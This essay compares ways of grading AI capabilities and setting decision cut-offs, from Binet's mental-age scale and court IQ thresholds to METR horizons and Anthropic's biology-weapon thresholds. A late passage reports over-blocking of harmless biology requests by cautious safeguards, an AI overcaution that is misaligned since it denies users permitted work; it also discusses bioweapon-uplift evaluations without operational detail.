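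Even the enlarged set had few tasks long enough to challenge Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and researchers had often guessed how long those tasks would take humans. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Binet's scale had the same ceiling problem, but here it produces a wide margin of error instead of a maximum score.

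METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. It also reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

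The November study also includes work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nonetheless rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has no automatic way to tell success from failure on such tasks, and it needs that information to fit the curve that produces a horizon.

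### How well the numbers hold up

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

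On the longer tasks, METR's professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and the original method uses times from the successes alone. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks that many people fail are harder than the successful times indicate. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change even the doubling time.

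Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon is therefore not a fixed amount of progress in AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time. Stern and Peters had disagreed about the same problem with years of mental age.

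The choice of tasks and the testing conditions also greatly affect the result. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to another set of machine-learning tasks and put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Under that condition, GPT-5.5's horizon was only about three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019.

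The sharpest criticism comes from Naam (2026), who in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Naam converted scores from an index by the research group Epoch AI instead of using METR's own measurements.

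This kind of gap is unsurprising, since Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Differences between norm groups may explain more of it. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, the difference between maintainers and contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 unexplained. Naam also mentions the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

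The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. METR's figures are good evidence that models are rapidly becoming able to do longer technical tasks with checkable answers. An employer who wants to know what a model can do unsupervised in a particular office should test it on that office's work.

### Rating what each task demands

A tester can rate each task on several scales of difficulty instead of one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric runs from level 0, for no such demand, to 5 and above. A language model assigns the levels for every question. The researchers applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models.

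The scores come from curves like METR's, with the level of a demand in place of human time. To find a model's ability in logical reasoning, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of logical reasoning required, using questions on which no other demand is higher. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent. They repeat this for every rubric to get a skill profile.

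Demand ratings handle uneven skills much better than a mental age does. Suppose a question needs level 4 knowledge of science but only level 1 reasoning. A person might find it harder than a question that needs level 3 reasoning and no special knowledge, while a model with wide knowledge and weak reasoning would find it easier. An age scale has to rank the two questions the same way for everybody, but demand ratings allow the order to depend on the test-taker. Testers can also use the ratings to predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues found that these predictions were better than those from other methods, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

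Rubric writers decide what counts as a demand, however, and they can miss one. In KidGym, models made fewer counting errors when Ye and colleagues enlarged the pictures. Someone who had rated those items only for arithmetic would have wrongly concluded that the models could hardly count. Using a language model as the rater is a smaller concern, since people can check a sample of its ratings.

### Levels written by experts

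The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed a simpler profile for policymakers. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) describes nine scales, each with five levels. Experts in AI and psychology wrote the levels, putting the abilities that are hardest for AI systems at the top. Level 5 corresponds to full human ability.

The OECD rated the AI systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language, for creativity, for vision, and for knowledge, learning and memory. It rated them at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Those ratings are two years old and do not describe current models.

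Experts choose the level whose description best fits the published evidence, without using a formula. This lets them include abilities such as creativity, for which good tests are scarce, but two panels might read the same evidence differently, which was part of the trouble Binet and Simon had with doctors' certificates. The five levels are also coarse, so a model can improve a good deal without moving up. But the OECD keeps the nine ratings separate, so a strength in language cannot hide a weakness in handling objects.

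### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses a profile of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, which a model earns by passing tests of narrower skills within that ability.

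GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, and none for storing new long-term memories. The method works even if tasks that are harder for humans are not harder for AI systems, because the score is the sum of the points earned, and passing a harder task gives no credit for easier ones.

The profile is more useful than the total. A model that earned 5 or 6 points for every ability would also score about 57, but it would have very different uses. The equal weights are a convention, as in Binet's scale. Hendrycks and colleagues compared intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, the scores should not be added, because a strong ability cannot make up for a missing one. The scale also stops at 100, the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot rank models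 that exceed that adult in every ability.

### Difficulty from AI results alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, leaves people out of the calculation. Its Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, combines the results of many models on dozens of benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α:

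score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. The fit would be just as good if every C and D rose by the same amount, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 73 per cent on the easier benchmark and 27 per cent on the harder one. A model with a capability of 130 would score 27 and 5 per cent. If a third model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50 per cent, its capability is 160. The index can therefore compare models that share no benchmark, provided other models link them, much as Thorndike and colleagues linked fifth-graders to college graduates.

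The order of difficulty comes from models, so nobody has to check that a human order applies to them. The index also has no fixed ceiling, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as long as some models score between the extremes. Unlike a percentile, it does not fall just because better models arrive. But a score of 150 has no everyday meaning, and a single number cannot show that a model is excellent at programming and poor at counting objects in a picture. The residuals, the differences between predicted and actual scores, are worth publishing beside the index because they show where a model is unexpectedly weak.

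People also use the index to measure how fast models are improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized a METR assessment in which Anthropic's models had risen on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Comparing rates this way means treating a step from 130 to 140 as equal to one from 150 to 160. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability justifies treating such steps as equal. Lewis maintains that a good measure can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

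Lewis's objection applies to every scale here, though not equally. On the Epoch index, steps of equal size multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the unit has a meaning. Whether it also measures general capability depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, but noted that these metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

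### Choosing between the scales

The time horizon is probably the most informative of these measures for a developer tracking one kind of paid technical work, because it measures how much human work is involved. The Epoch index is better for ranking models that have taken different tests. Neither helps much in deciding whether a model can be trusted with a particular unfamiliar task. That decision requires separate results for separate abilities, and of the profiles here, Zhou and colleagues' has the clearest method for turning those results into a prediction.

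| Scale | What orders the tasks | Who supplies the norm | How the tester computes the score | What happens to an uneven profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binet–Simon, 1911 | Age at which children typically pass | Paris schoolchildren | Basal level plus a fifth of a year for each further pass | The total hides gaps and depends on where credit starts |
| Thorndike's CAVD | Share of a group that succeeds, converted to standard deviations | School pupils, students and other adults | Levels at which the subject gets at least 20 of 40 tasks right | Strength in two kinds of task can make up for failure in the other two |
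| METR's time horizon | Time that skilled people need | Professionals who complete the task | Human time at which a fitted curve crosses 50% | One number averages over skills, unless the tester reports each field separately |
| Zhou and colleagues' demand scales | Level of each demand in a written rubric | The rubric's writers, with a language model as rater | Level at which success crosses 50%, for each demand | Stays visible, if the rubrics include the relevant demand |
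| OECD indicators | Experts' view of what AI systems find hard | Experts, with full human ability at the top | Experts match the evidence to one of five levels | Stays visible across nine coarse scales |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | No single order; tests fall under ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Up to 10 points for each ability, added together | Visible in the ten scores but not in the total |
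| Epoch Capabilities Index | Difficulty estimated from AI results | Other AI models | Capability that best fits the model's benchmark scores | Hidden in the index, though the residuals show it |

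## Setting a cut-off on a graded scale

To base a decision on a graded scale, someone has to choose a cut-off and attach an action to it, such as moving a child to a special class or restricting access to a model. This is true whether the scale's units are years of age, hours of human work or points on an index. Evidence about difficulty determines where a task belongs on the scale, but the right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

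Suppose that p is the chance that a subject really is past the point where action is right, A is the cost of acting unnecessarily, and B is the cost of failing to act. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)A and the expected cost of not acting is pB, so it is better to act when

p > A / (A + B)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision-maker should act when p is above 50 per cent. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

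In their 1905 paper, Binet and Simon wrote that a place in a special class could never be a mark of distinction, and that examiners must keep it off the records of children who did not merit it. They added that frequent mistakes might ruin the reputation of the new classes. They did not quantify either harm.

### Two years behind, or three

In the 1911 manual, Binet and Simon told examiners not to consider a child defective in intelligence, however little he knew, unless he was more than two years behind on the scale. The lowest level was three, so a five-year-old who passed only that level was exactly two years behind. The cut-off could therefore identify hardly any children under six.

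Schools defined a pupil as retarded differently, by whether he was three years behind in school. Binet and Simon tested 14 such pupils and found them between one and five years behind on the scale. At least one of the 14 was therefore classified differently under the two cut-offs, though neither depended on a mistake about how hard anything was. A school can reasonably use its own cut-off to decide who needs extra teaching, but a child who is only a year behind on the scale probably needs help with lessons more than a special class.

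### Diagnostic bands

Examiners matched the three diagnoses of the time to age levels for adults and for children whose development seemed to have stopped. Clara Harrison Town, who translated Binet and Simon's manual, wrote in her preface that Binet had based the boundaries between the diagnoses on language.

| Diagnostic term of the time | Age levels | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Idiot | One and two | Gesture only |
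| Imbecile | Three to seven | Speech |
| Moron | Eight to twelve | Speech, with the ability to learn reading and writing |

These boundaries solved the problem of the contradictory certificates, because two doctors who used the same tests would now usually choose the same word. They also had some basis in how children develop. But they didn't show what should be done with the people in each band. For example, a man's ability to learn to read is not a reason to confine or release him. The manual also includes a warning that adults have no single level but several, depending on social class, which is hard to reconcile with one upper boundary for everybody.

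The American psychologist Henry Goddard did the most to spread the bands. He directed research at the Vineland Training School, where Doll later compared residents with schoolchildren. In his introduction to Binet and Simon's papers, Goddard recalled that he at first thought the 1908 scale "too easy, too simple", then tried it and found that it sorted the residents much as the staff did from experience. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a pamphlet on the tests and 88,000 record forms. The agreement at Vineland was fair evidence that the scale could rank people already living in an institution, but no evidence that people outside with the same scores belonged in one.

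Goddard drew that conclusion anyway. The American association of doctors and superintendents in the field adopted his version of the bands in 1910. He argued that people in the highest band, whom others took for normal, should live in institutions and not have children. His assistants tested immigrants at Ellis Island through interpreters, and he reported that about four-fifths of the adults in several small groups were "feeble-minded". The army's results later showed the weakness of the upper boundary. If the average recruit had a mental age of about thirteen, a band that ended at twelve included nearly half of the men.

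The labels had legal consequences. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck. Examiners had put her mental age at nine on Terman's revision, though her teachers had given her good marks. States sterilized more than 60,000 Americans under such laws during the twentieth century, many of them with one of the three labels on file. In 1928 Goddard withdrew his view that people in the highest band were incurable and generally needed institutions. The cut-off was never based on a comparison of harms, and the people harmed by mistakes had no part in setting it. But moving the cut-off would not have been enough, because no score could have justified the operation.

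### A score of 9.4 and a cut-off of 10

Even a well-chosen cut-off will sort some people wrongly, because scores vary from one test to the next. Binet distrusted fractions of a year because of this error. Stern's retests, in which half of the children changed by more than five IQ points, allow a rough estimate of its size. If the errors follow a normal curve and the children's real standing did not change, the standard error of one test is about 5.2 points, or half a year of mental age for a ten-year-old.

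If the standard error is slightly larger, at 0.6 years, and the cut-off is 10, a subject who scores 9.4 is one standard error below the cut-off. If errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the subject, the chance that the subject's true level is 10 or above is about 16 per cent. Whether to act on that chance depends on the consequences of misclassifying the subject.

| Cost of failing to act, compared with acting unnecessarily | Act if the chance exceeds | Lowest score at which to act |
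|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3 times as high | 25% | 9.6 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 9.2 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 8.6 |

For the subject at 9.4, acting is right if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The score that triggers action changes from row to row, but the true level that matters is 10 in all of them.

Other information can change the 16 per cent a great deal. If similar subjects have true levels that average 8, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance falls to 3 per cent, because a score of 9.4 is then more likely to be lucky. If the average is 11, the chance rises to 37 per cent. A borderline score should therefore worry a developer more if its previous model was already close to the threshold than if that model was far below it.

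Repeated testing helps if the errors are independent. An average of 9.4 over four examinations has a standard error of 0.3, which leaves a chance of only 2 per cent. But repetition does not reduce errors that recur every time. The invented model scored 11.8 or 15.6 depending on where the examiner started, so that choice alone would put it below or above a cut-off of 13. The gap between the two scores is more than six times the standard error of a single examination.

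### *Hall v. Florida*

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida cut-off that made no allowance for measurement error. The Court had earlier rejected a rule based on mental age in *Penry*, and later banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Florida's law required a prisoner to show an IQ of 70 or below before a court would hear any other evidence of disability, and Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a 1978 murder, had a score of 71.

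The cut-off of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, so it is based on the spread of scores, not on the consequences of an error. On a normal curve, about 2.3 per cent of people score 70 or below, and about 4.8 per cent score 75 or below. The cut-off has also changed without the tests becoming easier or harder. As Justice Samuel Alito noted in dissent, the main professional association raised it from 70 to between 70 and 75 in 1992, then returned it to about 70 in 2002.

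The Court held, by five votes to four, that a score of 71 represents a range from 66 to 76, with 95 per cent confidence. When a score lies within the test's margin of error, the prisoner must be allowed to present further evidence, including evidence of how he copes with everyday life. The ruling did not change the definition of disability, but a score near the cut-off no longer ends the case.

Alito thought the majority had misused the statistics. The majority had assumed a margin of five points, but the standard error of Hall's latest test was 2.16. A score of 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 leaves about a 17 per cent chance that the true score is 70 or below, and a score of 74 leaves about 2.5 per cent. States may require a prisoner to prove that he is more likely than not to be disabled, and Alito did not see why such small chances should be enough. He wanted legislatures to choose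 the level of confidence.

He was right that statistics alone cannot settle this choice, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. But the majority's judgment was better. On the same assumptions, Hall's score of 71 left a chance of about 32 per cent that his true score was 70 or below. The ruling gave him only a hearing on that basis, not an exemption, and an unnecessary hearing does far less harm than executing someone whom the Constitution protects.

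Alito also argued that Florida already dealt with error by letting prisoners submit several scores. Hall's lawyers listed four valid scores: 71, 72, 73 and 80. Their standard deviation is 4.1, nearly twice the published standard error of his latest test, so that figure may understate how much his results varied. The majority added that a flaw in a test, or in how examiners give it, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. The Court has still not settled how to combine several scores. According to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*, it took up a case on that question but dismissed it in May 2026 by five votes to four.

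### Anthropic's biology thresholds

AI developers use cut-offs called *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known kinds, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) put the model past CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic therefore applied the same expanded biology safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. On a graded scale, evaluators can thus give a new model the same classification as an earlier one it resembles.

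In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific scenarios and graders scored their reports.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest mark for feasibility that any report has received so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
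| Participants who said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |

The estimate of time saved nearly doubled in two months, but the reports remained far from feasible. Anthropic found that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, yet often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, so their marks may understate what it could do with better tools.

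Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's results are graded but its threshold is stated in words, so nobody outside can calculate how close the results are to the threshold. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

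The small size of the exercise adds to the uncertainty. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Even if their opinions were accurate, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 57 and 93 per cent. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. A developer cannot repeat a trial with teams of scientists hundreds of times, as it can with an automated test.

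### Moving the threshold, or adding more

Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher bar. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but they should also apply the new wording to earlier models' results. Otherwise two verdicts of "not CB-2" may mean different things, as two doctors' certificates did.

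*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes several cut-offs below the final threshold, each with a response that the developer fixes in advance. Partial ability then becomes a reason to escalate, and the developer has to justify not doing so, whereas with only a final threshold, any missing ability is a reason to conclude that a model has not crossed it. This is a good use of a graded scale. In the November exercise, for example, a developer could have promised another round of tests if the estimate of time saved passed ten working days. Each extra level brings its own borderline cases, but a mistake at a lower level leads only to some unnecessary testing.

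A cautious cut-off can block users' harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Even a low error rate produces many false positives when nearly all requests are harmless. In a hypothetical case where 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

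A developer can reduce both misuse and the blocking of legitimate work by treating users differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The same score can justify different decisions for the two products because their users are not equally likely to mean harm.

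### When the danger lies in one skill

A total score is a poor basis for such decisions. Suppose one model scores 50 per cent on each of five skills, and another scores 100 per cent on one skill and 37.5 per cent on the other four. Both have the same total, so no cut-off on the total can separate them, but the second model may be much more dangerous if its perfect score is in finding security flaws in software.

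An average score can also overstate the risk when a harmful project needs every skill. Suppose a project has five stages, and a model has a 90 per cent chance of success at four of them and 10 per cent at the fifth. Its average is 74 per cent, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. Anthropic's reasoning about disqualifying weaknesses follows this pattern and is sound as long as the user cannot make up for the weakness. A team that can carry out the fifth stage itself raises the chance of success to about 66 per cent.

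The rewording of CB-2 matters because weakness at one stage counts much more against a model that has to replace the specialists than against one that only has to help them. Developers should therefore publish results for each stage and explain which stages they expect an attacker to manage without the model.

### The case for pass or fail

If there is only one decision to make, a graded scale may be a waste of effort. A test item is most informative about subjects who have an even chance of passing it. In the Rasch model, the information from one item is P(1 − P), and the standard error of the subject's ability is

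SE = 1 / √ΣP(1 − P)

For a subject exactly at the cut-off, twenty items of matching difficulty give a total information of 20 × 0.25 = 5 and a standard error of 0.45. If the tester spreads the twenty items evenly from four units below the cut-off to four units above it, the total is only 2.3 and the standard error is 0.66. The spread-out test would need about 43 items to be as precise at the cut-off.

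A pass-fail test also does not depend on models sharing the human order of difficulty, because the tester infers nothing from easier items. If the worry is that a model can carry out one dangerous procedure from start to finish, the most direct test is a safe imitation of that procedure.

A pass-fail test works best when the decision is final and the dangerous skill is well understood, which is rarely true of model releases. Anthropic had to make the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within a single year, and four failures in a row would not have shown whether the models were getting closer to passing. For a recurring decision, graded results are worth the extra effort, and the developer can still add a pass-fail test for any skill that would be dangerous by itself.
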